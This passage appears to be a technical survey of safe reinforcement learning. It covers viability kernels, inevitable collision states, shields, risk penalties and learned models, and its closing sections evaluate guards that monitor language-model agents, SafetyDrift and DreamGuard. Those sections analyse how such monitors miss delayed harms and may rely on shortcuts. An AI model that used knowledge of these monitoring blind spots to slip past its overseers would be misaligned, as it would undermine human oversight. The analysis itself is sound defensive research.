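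### Which assumption suits a shield

Designers of shields, such as Könighofer and colleagues, usually score an action by its least future harm, or by its least harm within a limited horizon.

This is justified if the shield will also control the later decisions. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a shield still running at the slow bank makes the boat moor whatever the pilot prefers. Under the combined policy of the pilot and shield, the expected harm is 0 for (D) and 0.19 for (B), the same as their least harms.

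The two measures agree exactly only if the shield's later control is strict. Suppose the slow bank also had a shallow mooring with a harm of 0.08. The shield would permit it, so (D), scored as 0 at the pier, could lead to a harm of 0.08. Setting δ to 1 in the shield that Könighofer and colleagues describe prevents this by permitting only the safest actions, but it also removes most of the agent's freedom.

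Control can also be unreliable. If the shield fails at the slow bank one time in twenty, regardless of what the pilot wants to do, the expected harm of (D) is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. A pilot who noticed the failures and took the channel whenever one occurred would raise the expected harm to 0.05.

A shield that covers only the first action is like a friend whom Procrastinate asks for advice. Actualists argue that since the friend should tell him to decline, he ought to decline. Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson, who defend possibilism, reject that conclusion but agree that the friend should tell him to decline. Feldman compares giving this advice to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If the child ought to turn right and lives depend on it, we shouldn't say "turn right". These possibilists and the actualists thus agree that an outsider who can influence only the first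 step should go by what the agent will do, which for a shield means expected future harm.

That requires a forecast of the agent's behaviour without the shield, and records made with the shield on can be misleading. A pilot whose shield always blocks the wrong turn has a perfect mooring record whether p is 0 or 0.3. Similarly, the Snake agents that trained with a shield played safely while it was on but did worse than the unshielded agent once it was off.

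## How a safe-looking action makes harm unavoidable

A forecast of the pilot's behaviour matters only while that behaviour can still change the outcome. Once the boat is in the fast channel, it will go over the falls whether the pilot is careful or reckless. But the boat is still undamaged at that point, so a list of harmful states that contains only "wrecked" omits the fast channel.

A state is viable if some policy starting there avoids the harm event forever. The viability kernel is the set of all viable states. In an unviable state, harm has not yet occurred, but no policy is guaranteed to prevent it. Least future harm, L, is therefore 0 in a viable state and above 0 in an unviable one.

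The boat has three viable states: above the falls, at the slow bank and safe. The fast channel is unviable. Both autopilot states are also unviable because the boat may strike a rock and the pilot can't prevent it, though the boat will probably get through. The next few examples leave out chance, so every unviable state in them is certain to lead to harm.

### The same idea in three fields

According to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011), the theory began in 1976 as a mathematical translation of the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" became a rule that allows several possible futures from each state. "Necessity" became a set of constraints that the system must satisfy at every moment, such as scarcity in an economy or obstacles around a robot. From some starting states, every possible future eventually breaks the constraints.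 The kernel contains the states with at least one future that always satisfies them.

In robotics, Fraichard and Asama's paper *Inevitable collision states* defines these as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows, given how the robot and the obstacles move. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a wall. LaValle doesn't include a car stuck in a dead-end alley that it can't reverse out of. That state is viable because the car can stop there and stay unharmed, though the state may be useless.

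Reinforcement learning researchers refer to dead ends or irrecoverable states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. They ask the engineer to list only the unsafe states, such as a robot lying on the ground, because listing the irrecoverable ones would require knowing how actions change the system's state. Once somebody has chosen the unsafe set F, the transition probabilities determine the kernel.

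### The action that settles the harm

Suppose an agent starts in a viable state, chance plays no part, and harm eventually occurs. Some action must have taken the agent out of the kernel and made harm unavoidable. The damage may come much later, during an action that was the best one available at the time.

The shopping agent with the overfull cart made harm unavoidable when it first removed a small item, not when it checked out. Schmalz and Jain's "fault" is the same kind of action. The agent's later actions may affect how bad the harm is, or how much blame the agent deserves, but not whether the harm occurs.

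The surroundings may not show where the unviable states begin. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave full of winding corridors, where no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. Every state inside the cave is unviable, and so is every state outside it from which the plane can no longer turn away. The action that makes the crash unavoidable therefore happens in open air, before the plane enters the cave.

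### A car and an obstacle

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead, on a road too narrow to swerve on. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 8 m/s every second. If the driver brakes now, the car stops in 20/8 = 2.5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it covers 25 m and stops 5 m short of the obstacle.

If the driver waits one second before braking, nothing bad happens in that second, but the car is then 10 m from the obstacle and needs 25 m to stop. Full braking reduces the square of the speed by 2 × 8 = 16 for every metre travelled, so the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 16 × 10), or about 15.5 m/s. The immediate harm of waiting is 0, and its least future harm is 1.

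The general boundary comes from the same steps. At speed v with braking b, the car stops in v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so

Stopping distance = (v/b) × (v/2) = v²/2b

The state is viable if the obstacle is further away than this, and unviable if it is nearer. At exactly this distance the car just touches the obstacle, which we can count as a collision. Fraichard (2007) derives the same formula in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*. Because the distance grows with the square of the speed, the car needs about 1.6 m at 5 m/s but 100 m at 40 m/s. Two cars at the same spot can therefore differ in viability if their speeds differ, so the description of the state must include speed.

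The driver has 5 m to spare, which the car covers in a quarter of a second at 20 m/s. The table shows what happens if the driver brakes as hard as possible after different delays.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Result | Time from now until the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 26 m | Stops 1 m short | No crash |
| 0.3 s | 24 m | Hits at 4 m/s | 2.3 s |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | Hits at 8.9 m/s | 1.9 s |
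| 1 s | 10 m | Hits at 15.5 m/s | 1.6 s |
| 1.5 s | 0 m | Hits at 20 m/s | 1.5 s |

A check could look a fixed time ahead and allow a delay if some way of driving avoids a collision within that time. The last column shows the shortest lookahead that catches each mistake. A one-second check allows every delay in the table, and a two-second check catches delays of half a second or more but misses the delay of 0.3 seconds. The mildest mistakes need the longest lookahead because the car almost stops in time, so it reaches the obstacle late and slowly. To catch every mistake, the check has to look 2.75 seconds ahead, which is a quarter of a second of delay plus the 2.5 seconds the car takes to stop.

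Repeating a short check doesn't correct the error. A car that ran a two-second check continuously, and braked only when the check failed, would start braking 24 m from the obstacle, because full braking for two seconds covers 24 m. It would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. With a one-second check, it would start braking at 16 m and hit the obstacle at 12 m/s.

### Obstacles that move

If the obstacle is coming towards the car at speed w, the car has to brake to a stop and then reverse until it reaches speed w in the other direction. Assuming it can accelerate backwards as hard as it can brake, Fraichard gives the distance it needs as (v + w)²/2b. For an obstacle approaching at 10 m/s, this is about 56.3 m, instead of the 25 m needed just to stop.

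Suppose the obstacle is 56 m away, just too close. After 2.5 seconds of braking, the car has stopped and the obstacle is still 6 m away, so a check that looks ahead only for the car's stopping time detects no collision. The obstacle hits the car one second later. Fraichard concludes that looking ahead for the stopping time is enough among stationary objects, but that a robot among moving objects should generally look ahead indefinitely, or at least for the time it needs to reach a safe destination.

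Fraichard then compared these requirements with the methods real robots used in crowds. The museum guides Minerva and Rhino took their own stopping distance into account but treated moving people as stationary. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the main railway station in Ulm, predicted people's movements but ignored collisions beyond a fixed horizon. None of the robots had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that people kept out of their way. If so, the accident record reflects people's caution as much as how well the robots checked for collisions.

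### Working backwards from the bad states

A formula gives the boundary for the car. When the model has finitely many states, we can instead find the kernel by the following steps.

1. Start with a set U that contains only the harmful states, F.
2. Look at every state outside U. If each of its actions can lead into U, add the state to U.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The states outside U are the kernel. Each has an action that can't lead into U, so the agent can stay outside U forever by always choosing such an action. From a state inside U, every action may move the agent to a state that joined U earlier, and from there to a still earlier one, until it reaches F.

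Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, apply the same rule to tasks with a fixed number of steps, working back from the last step to the first. For each state, they also record which actions can't lead into U. An agent that keeps to those actions never enters an unsafe state.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates viability with a hovering spaceship. The ship has four states in the air, numbered from the top down, and a fifth in which it has crashed. It can fall or use either of two levels of thrust, and gravity is stronger near the ground. The moves in this table are one set that fits the paper's description.

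| State | Fall | Low thrust | High thrust | Actions that keep the ship viable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To 2 | Stay at 1 | Stay at 1 | 3 |
| 2 | To 3 | Stay at 2 | To 1 | 3 |
| 3 | To 5 | To 4 | Stay at 3 | 1 |
| 4 | To 5 | To 5 | To 5 | 0 |

At the start, U contains only state 5. The first round adds state 4 because all three of its actions lead to a crash. State 3 stays out because high thrust holds the ship there. The second round checks state 3 again now that state 4 is in U, but high thrust still holds the ship in state 3, so the round adds nothing and the calculation ends. The kernel is states 1, 2 and 3.

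The last column shows the safety measure named in the title of Heim and colleagues' paper. It counts the actions that keep the ship in the kernel, so it gives some warning before the ship leaves. In state 3, the ship can hover forever, but only if it chooses high thrust every time, and it can never climb back to state 2.

Now suppose the high thruster breaks. The first round adds state 4 as before, and the second adds state 3, because low thrust leads to state 4 and falling leads to a crash. States 1 and 2 remain viable. A ship at state 3 has become unviable without moving. An action that wastes fuel or damages a tool can therefore take an agent out of the kernel without bringing it closer to F, provided the state description includes the fuel and the tool.

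### A one-step test with a longer list of bad states

Immediate harm was the sum of P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′), where h was 1 in the harmful states. If we also set h to 1 in every unviable state, the results change, although the calculation still covers only one step.

| Action | Immediate harm, with only the wreck as bad | Immediate harm, with unviable states also bad | Least future harm |
|---|---|---|---|
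| (A) Push off hard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (B) Set the autopilot | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| (C) Drift into the fast channel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (D) Drift along the slow bank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The longer list gives 0 exactly when least future harm is 0. A check that tolerates no risk therefore needs only one step of lookahead, because computing the kernel has already accounted for the later steps. The longer list is too crude for a check that tolerates some risk, since it gives (B) a score of 1 even though four boats in five would come through safely.

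Evans, Betz and colleagues tested such a check on a small race car in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022). They computed the kernel for a track in advance, with running into the boundary as the harm. While a learning program drove the car, a supervisor predicted where each proposed steering angle would put the car one planning step later. If that state was in the kernel, the supervisor let the action through. Otherwise it steered the car towards the centre line. The car never crashed in training. However, being in the kernel guarantees only that some safe action exists. Steering for the centre line may not be a safe action, so the guarantee also depends on the quality of the fallback.

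*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes how, inside the kernel, the requirement to avoid failure for ever reduces to a limit on the next action. We can therefore delete every state outside the kernel and every action that leads out of it, and treat what remains as an ordinary decision problem in which the agent can pursue any goal. The greatest future harm in this reduced problem is 0, so we don't need to forecast the agent's behaviour as long as the check keeps running.

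### How far ahead is far enough

A designer who hasn't computed the kernel can get the same protection from lookahead if inevitable harm always arrives soon enough. Thomas and colleagues require that there be a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of H* actions reaches an unsafe state. If some sequence of H* actions avoids unsafe states, the state it starts from isn't irrecoverable, so it is viable. Checking an action therefore requires looking at the action itself and the H* steps after it. For the car at 20 m/s, the 2.5-second stopping time corresponds to H*.

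Every deterministic model with finitely many states meets this condition. Heim and colleagues prove that harm comes within as many steps as there are unviable states. The agent can visit each unviable state only once on the way to harm, because if it could return to one, it could repeat the loop forever and avoid harm, which would make the state viable. The spaceship with working thrusters has one unviable state, so harm comes no later than one step after the action. In a large model, the bound may be too high to be useful in practice.

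The condition can fail when states vary continuously. For example, suppose an unsteered ball near the top of a rounded hill doubles its distance from the top every second, and harm occurs when it is a metre away. A ball that starts a centimetre from the top takes about 7 seconds, and one that starts a millimetre away takes about 10. We can make the time as long as we like by starting the ball closer, so no fixed lookahead is long enough for every case. Massiani and colleagues point out that smooth models often predict unlimited delays of this kind even though real machines fail sooner.

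They also observe that when the maximum delay is long, an agent can act in a way that postpones an inevitable failure for a long time. During that time, an observer sees an agent that has done no harm.

In practice, H* may be unknown. Choosing a very long lookahead to be safe would let model errors build up. Thomas and colleagues tried lookaheads of 5 and 10 steps on simulated robots, for which failure usually meant falling over, and found that 10 worked slightly better. Ten steps could be far too few for slower dangers, such as a canal with no exits and a weir at the end.

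### When chance plays a part

When the model includes chance, harm may not be certain even if no policy can be sure of avoiding it. This is the case for the boat on autopilot, while for the boat in the fast channel harm is certain. Viability has three common definitions in such cases.

- In the worst-case version, some policy must avoid harm whatever happens, within a stated range of disturbances. The probabilities of the disturbances don't matter.
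- In the almost-sure version, some policy must avoid harm with probability 1.
- In the threshold version, some policy must keep the probability of harm at or below a limit ε.

In a model with finitely many states, the worst-case and almost-sure versions agree if the range of disturbances includes everything that has a positive probability. Any route to harm takes finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so the whole route has a positive probability too. The backward steps above use this rule, since a state joins U if every action *can* lead to U. The two versions differ if an engineer designs for winds up to a certain strength and the real wind can exceed it. A policy may then pass the worst-case test and still carry a risk.

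In the threshold version, the kernel grows as ε rises. At ε = 0, the boat's kernel contains its three viable states. At ε = 0.1 it also contains the autopilot state with two minutes gone, and at ε = 0.2 it also contains the autopilot state with one minute gone. The fast channel enters the kernel only at ε = 1, when everything passes the test.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that starts within the limit may leave it through bad luck, whereas an agent that starts in the strict kernel can stay there forever. For example, pushing off hard (A) passes a limit of 0.1 because its least future harm is 0.05, yet one of its possible next states is the wreck. A check therefore has to use the action's least future harm rather than whether the next state is on an approved list.

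The strict versions fail when some risk is always present. If the river has a 0.001 chance of a freak storm each minute, the first backward round adds every state to U, leaving the kernel empty. When no state is safe against every disturbance, Massiani and colleagues advise limiting the risk instead. On this river, such a limit is useful only over a finite period.

Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found a similar problem in crowds of people or robots, where so many states may lead to an inevitable collision that a robot avoiding them all has to stop and wait too often. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, they therefore estimate a probability of collision for each state and let the robot accept a certain amount of risk.

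"Unavoidable" has then become a matter of degree, and L measures the degree. An action adds to the harm that nobody can later prevent by the amount

Added unavoidable harm = L(s, a) − L(s)

The harm an action makes unavoidable is the least harm possible after it minus L(s), the least harm possible before it. Above the falls, L(s) is 0, so the four actions add 0.05, 0.19, 1 and 0. If chance plays no role, every action adds 0 except the one that takes the state out of the kernel, which adds 1. When outcomes depend on chance, several actions may each add a fraction.

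The expected future harm from what the agent will really do is the L of the starting state, which is the best case, plus the average total that the agent's own choices add. Luck also moves L up and down, but those movements average out to zero. For the pilot who takes the fast channel three times in ten, the expected future harm of (B) is 0.433, of which setting the autopilot adds 0.19 and the choice at the slow bank adds an average of 0.243.

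### The cost of computing the kernel

The backward steps are simple, but each one covers every state. Evans and colleagues divided each metre of the track into 40 parts in both directions and the car's heading into 41 angles, which makes 65,600 states per square metre. They kept the speed constant, and allowing 40 speeds would have raised the count to 2.6 million. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions take six numbers, so with only 100 values for each, the model has a trillion states.

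Dividing the problem by obstacle doesn't work either. A car may be able to avoid a tree by steering left and a wall by steering right but unable to avoid both, so a state that is viable with either obstacle alone can be unviable with both. In *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* (2011), Althoff, Brand and colleagues give this as one reason inevitable collision states have seen limited use, since a new object forces the robot to restart the calculation. Their modified method adds obstacles one at a time. On the general problem, LaValle writes in his textbook that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is in the region of inevitable collision.

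Designers therefore approximate the kernel. Stopping the backward steps early is a dangerous way to do this, because U will be missing some states that later rounds would have added. For example, after one round with the broken thruster, state 3 of the spaceship still looks viable. A cautious approximation lies entirely inside the kernel, so it may reject safe states but never accepts an unviable one.

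The smaller set must lie inside the kernel, and the agent must also be able to stay in it, which means that every state in the set needs an action that can't lead out. The viable states in which the car is moving towards the obstacle faster than 15 m/s don't meet the second requirement, because the car must eventually either slow down or hit the obstacle. A check that allowed only these states would soon have to reject every action.

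One way to get a suitable set is to assume that the brakes are weaker than they are. With an assumed braking of 6 m/s² instead of 8, the car at 20 m/s must stay more than 33 m from the obstacle, and the real brakes can always keep it within that limit. But this cautious check rejects the car in the example, which could still stop from 30 m. A check that overestimates the brakes can accept a car that is certain to crash, such as one at 30 m when the check assumes 8 but the road is wet and the true figure is 6.

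Another way to check whether a state is viable is to test a single escape plan, as in the model predictive shielding described earlier. If full braking would bring the car to a safe stop, the state is viable, and there is no need to check the driver's other options. The test wrongly rejects states from which only swerving would work, and there may be many of these on an open road.

*Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* describes most approximations of inevitable collision states as either too cautious or lacking a proper guarantee. It adapts a kernel algorithm to the task, but with moving obstacles it can guarantee safety forever in only two special cases. Some designers accept the weaker guarantee that, if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be standing still when it happens.

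All these methods need a model of how the system moves. A soft-bodied or legged robot may not have an accurate one, in which case it has to find the edge of the kernel by trial, sometimes by crossing it.

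## Learning to recognise actions whose harm comes later

The backward steps that find the viability kernel use a table of where each action leads from each state. A learner without that table has only records of past runs, which list the states, the actions and whether harm occurred. A record shows when a boat went over a weir, but not which action made that unavoidable.

### Passing risk backward

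Suppose the pilot reaches a fork and can either moor or enter a canal. The canal has three stretches, no exits and a weir at the end. The learner keeps an estimate of least future harm for every action, starting at 0, and revises one estimate after each step:

New estimate for an action = smallest estimate among the actions in the next state, or 1 if the next state is harmful

This rule applies the recursion for least future harm to one observed step at a time. It is the Q-learning rule from the cliff example, with harm in place of reward. The table shows the estimates after each trip down the canal.

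| Trips so far | Enter the canal | First stretch | Second stretch | Third stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each trip moves the 1 back by one place, so the learner needs four wrecks to learn that entering the canal was the mistake. Only four of its 16 updates change anything. If it stores the first trip and works through it in reverse order, it needs only four updates after a single wreck.

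The learner assigns no risk to the actions that brought the boat to the fork, because mooring still has an estimate of 0 and so the smallest estimate at the fork is 0. The decisive action is the one with an estimate of 1 in a state where another action has an estimate of 0. Both results depend on a correct estimate for mooring. A learner that had never tried mooring would still have its starting estimate of 0, which happens to be correct here but could be wrong elsewhere.

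When outcomes depend on chance, one trip can be misleading, so learners usually move each estimate only part of the way towards its new value. If the learner moves each estimate halfway, the estimate for entering the canal is 0.06 after four wrecks and 0.19 after five, and it passes 0.9 only after twelve. A shield with a limit of 0.1 would start blocking the canal after the fifth wreck.

A quicker method is to mark every action as harmful in any run that ends in a wreck. This marks the action taken at the fork after only one wreck, but it also marks the harmless actions before it. The average of these marks over many runs gives the expected future harm under whatever policy produced the records, not the least future harm possible.

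### Dead ends in hospital records

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the backward rule to intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It calls a state a dead end if the patient will die whatever the treatment. The learner receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The paper proves that a treatment's correct value, with its sign reversed, is the lowest probability of death that could follow it, or its least future harm. A second network separately estimates the best chance of recovery, as a check on the first.

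The records covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps and grouped the treatments into 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They tested the networks on 2,942 patients whose records were not used in training.

A day before the recorded death, the method flagged just over 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Two days before, it classified only 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as heading towards unavoidable death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent.

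The strictest threshold for a flag was an estimated risk of death of only 0.25, so the flags don't identify true dead ends, where that estimate would be 1. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a flag as proof that nothing can help. They used the median estimate across treatments instead of the most optimistic one, because estimates for treatments that doctors seldom chose can be badly wrong.

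The labels are another weakness. "Death" in this study means the last entry in the record of a patient who died, which may come hours or days before biological death. It includes cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. The decision to stop treatment contributed to those deaths, so we can't conclude from the record that every treatment would have failed.

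The records also make it hard to separate the effect of a treatment from the reason for giving it. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased the doses. The higher doses may have harmed patients, or doctors may have raised the doses because patients were already getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues leave this causal question to later work and did not test the method at a second hospital.

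### Making failure too costly to choose

Most reinforcement learners already maximise a reward, so engineers often represent harm as a large loss. The loss has to outweigh anything the agent could earn on the way to failure. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a loss C must be if the agent incurs it at every step after a failure, for ever.

1. After an action that makes harm unavoidable, failure comes within H* steps. Until then the agent earns at most r_max per step, and afterwards it loses C per step.
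2. An agent that stays viable earns at least r_min per step for ever.
3. The best result in step 1 must be worse than the worst result in step 2. With a discount factor of γ, this requires

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

The table gives the smallest sufficient C when rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Steps until failure | C with γ = 0.99 | C with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | About 38,000 |
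| 500 | 151 | More than 10²² |

A penalty C of 0.11 can be enough because the agent keeps receiving it. For slower failures, the required C grows exponentially with the delay, and fastest for agents that discount the future heavily. A penalty that stops a robot from falling over may therefore have no effect on an action that causes harm 500 steps later.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for a single penalty at the moment of failure. If the time from an unviable state to failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty makes the best policy safe, and so does any larger penalty. In practice, a huge penalty can discourage exploration and make the calculation numerically unstable. Thomas and colleagues also found that a larger C reduced failures but slowed learning of the task.

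Penalties work less well when the designer wants to allow a small risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent can stay safe for no reward or fail for a reward of 1, and the designer will accept failure with a probability of 0.1. With a penalty below 10 the best policy always fails, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of failure is equally good, so no penalty makes the agent choose 0.1.

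A penalised agent may also travel along the edge of the kernel, where one slip is fatal. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) reduces this danger with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. A policy that uses only the n viable actions in a state can have an entropy of at most ln n. On a grid with a cliff, the maximum is 1.39 for a square with four viable moves and 1.10 for a square beside the cliff, which has three. An agent rewarded for entropy over the whole run therefore tends to stay where many actions are viable.

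Agents controlling a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot were trained without disturbances, then tested with random errors added to their actions. The pendulum's reward was higher for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle from which it could not recover, and it failed beyond 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood larger errors. Since only the temperature varied between these agents, the improvement probably comes from the bonus, but the tests did not compare it with another safety method.

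The bonus had drawbacks. The hopping robot moved more slowly at high temperatures and sometimes learned to stand still. On the cliff grid, a walker that maximised only entropy could settle in a far corner and never reach the goal. A high enough temperature also makes the bonus outweigh any fixed penalty.

### Simulating ahead in a learned model

Passing risk backward and penalising failure both require the learner to experience harm. A learned model lets the harm happen in simulation. Thomas and colleagues repeat the following steps:

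1. Run the agent and record what happens.
2. Fit several models that predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Start from recorded states and simulate H steps, picking one of the models at random for each step.
4. Update the agent's values and policy using both real and simulated steps, with the penalty for any failure.

If the models predict the weir correctly, all four of the pilot's wrecks can happen in simulation. The updates can carry risk estimates back more than H steps, because each simulated run ends in a state that already has one. In the canal, one-step simulations would be enough if the learner repeated them often.

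On four simulated robots, this method caused fewer failures than four methods that learn without a model, and it performed the tasks about as well or better. It also caused fewer failures than the same model-based learner without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty helps. The evidence for looking further ahead is weaker, because, as mentioned earlier, ten steps did only slightly better than five. The risk estimates in the four competing methods used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, so harm five steps away had at most 8 per cent of its full weight. Part of the improvement over those methods may come from how little weight they gave to later harm.

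The method that Thomas and colleagues tested also differs from the one their theory covers. The safety proof uses the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts, but the experiments used the average across models because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

Longer simulations reveal more distant dangers, but their errors compound because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose each simulated step has a 2 per cent chance of going seriously wrong, and half the runs that go wrong end in a false failure, one that wouldn't really happen. From a safe state, a 10-step simulation then predicts a false failure about 9 per cent of the time, and a 50-step simulation about 32 per cent. But the 10-step simulation can't show a weir 20 steps away. Errors can also hide a real danger, for example if the simulated boat drifts out of a canal that actually has no exit.

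*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by limiting simulations to situations that the model predicts well. The researchers fit several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of too little data. Inside these models, they train a filter that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one it permits. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each safe step and a large penalty if the system fails or enters a region where the models disagree. A simulation also stops when many small uncertainties have added up, but this doesn't count as a failure.

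The agent then acts in the real environment with the filter on, and the new data improve the models. Early on, the filter may block many harmless actions only because nobody has tried them, but it permits more actions as the well-understood region grows.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-legged walker, both simulated, with ten runs of each method. They compared it with these alternatives:

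- PPO-Lagrangian, which limits the average amount of failure.
- DH-RL, which learns a filter by direct interaction.
- Infoprop-Dyna, which uses a similar model but has no safety mechanism.

The new method had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the others, and at most one per run on the cart. Infoprop-Dyna performed both tasks best. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL could not learn from stored data, so they first practised for an equal number of steps, and their failures then did not count. On the walker, the new method soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extending the well-understood region when the state has many variables.

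They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The most important part was a more compact way for the filter to describe which actions it permits, without which the filter never became reliable. Another part starts many simulations from states shortly before an earlier simulated failure, where there may still be time to avoid it. Removing this part increased failures, which suggests that practice near the decisive action helps. But they did not vary how far ahead the filter looks, so we can't say how much of the hundredfold reduction comes from a longer horizon.

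### Labels for language-model agents

Failure is usually easy to detect for a robot, but harder for a language-model agent that reads files, runs code and sends emails, because the same email may be a leak or a routine report. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) collected 357 runs of such an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. It tracked the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible, then used fixed rules to turn these into five risk levels, from safe to violated. For example, a run counts as violated if the agent has read sensitive data and then does something irreversible after using the network.

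The rules are mostly based on which tool the agent used, not how the agent used it. They can't detect whether the agent removed the private details before sending an email, and Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that this may inflate the violation count.

They estimated how often runs move from one risk level to another and used the results to predict violations. They call a level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 0.85. This probability measures expected future harm over a short window. Despite the name, a state at that level need not be unviable, because an agent with confidential data and an email tool can still decide not to send the email.

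*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard on these runs. Before each action, the guard updates a compact summary of the run, predicts the state the action would lead to, and computes two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for risk built up over the run. The guard blocks the action if the immediate score is high, and holds it back as a precaution if the combined score is high.

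In training, the target for the built-up score depends only on how soon the first hazardous step comes.

| Steps before the first hazard | Target |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

These targets train the guard to detect nearby hazards rather than the actions that made them unavoidable. If the pilot entered a canal four steps before the weir, that action would have a target of 0, while a harmless adjustment just before the weir would have a target of 1. The backward rule would give both actions a risk of 1 and could also identify the fork as where the pilot had a safe alternative.

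Lin and colleagues illustrate long-term risk with an example that shows both problems. An agent is updating a vulnerable software package. The guard allows seven steps of reading and searching, then stops the eighth, a request to view the public Python package index. The labels mark that request as the first hazard, although viewing a public website seems harmless. The combined score is 0.007 one step earlier, so the guard gives no advance warning.

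For the other test sets, a language model proposed the first hazardous step and two people checked it. The reviewers chose exactly the same step in 80 to 88 per cent of cases. That agreement is good enough to judge whether a run was unsafe, but a one-step difference in warning time is hard to interpret.

### Where the early warnings come from

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard only on runs from *SafetyDrift*. They compared it with six other guards on *SafetyDrift* runs and on three sets of attacks against agents, in which most hazards are immediate. The table includes TRACES, another guard that tracks risk over a run.

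| Test set | Unsafe runs caught by DreamGuard | Safe runs stopped by DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught by TRACES | Safe runs stopped by TRACES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.3% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 16.2% | 21.8% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 72.8% | 36.1% |

On AgentDojo, a third guard, AgentDoG-1.5, caught almost as many unsafe runs as DreamGuard and stopped only 19.6 per cent of the safe ones. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while guards that use a language model to reason about each action took several seconds.

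DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard in 96.3 per cent of the unsafe *SafetyDrift* runs, by an average of 3.6 steps. The type of task, rather than recognition of delayed harm, could explain much of this result. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels, all 100 communication runs are violations, along with 80 of 100 data-handling runs, 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start, and no others, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8 per cent) and stop 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7 per cent).

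Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations, warned 3.7 steps ahead on average, and raised false alarms on 11.8 per cent of safe runs. It uses a separate risk table for each type of task, and the simple rule does about as well without using any information about the actions. DreamGuard receives the task instruction, so it could have learned the same shortcut. Its false-alarm rate is lower than the rule's, but its percentages suggest that the test set had only about 27 safe runs, which would make the difference two runs. Neither paper includes a guard given only the instruction, which would be a useful comparison.

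To find out which parts of DreamGuard matter, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the result on ASSE-Security.

| Version | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs stopped | Unsafe runs stopped before the first hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| No built-up score | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| No immediate score | 37.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| No running summary | 100% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

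The immediate score accounts for most of the unsafe runs caught. The built-up score adds some early warnings and removes more than half of the false alarms, so a longer view can improve accuracy as well as timing. The number of early warnings is a poor measure on its own, because the version without a summary (last row) gave the most but also stopped nearly three quarters of the safe runs.

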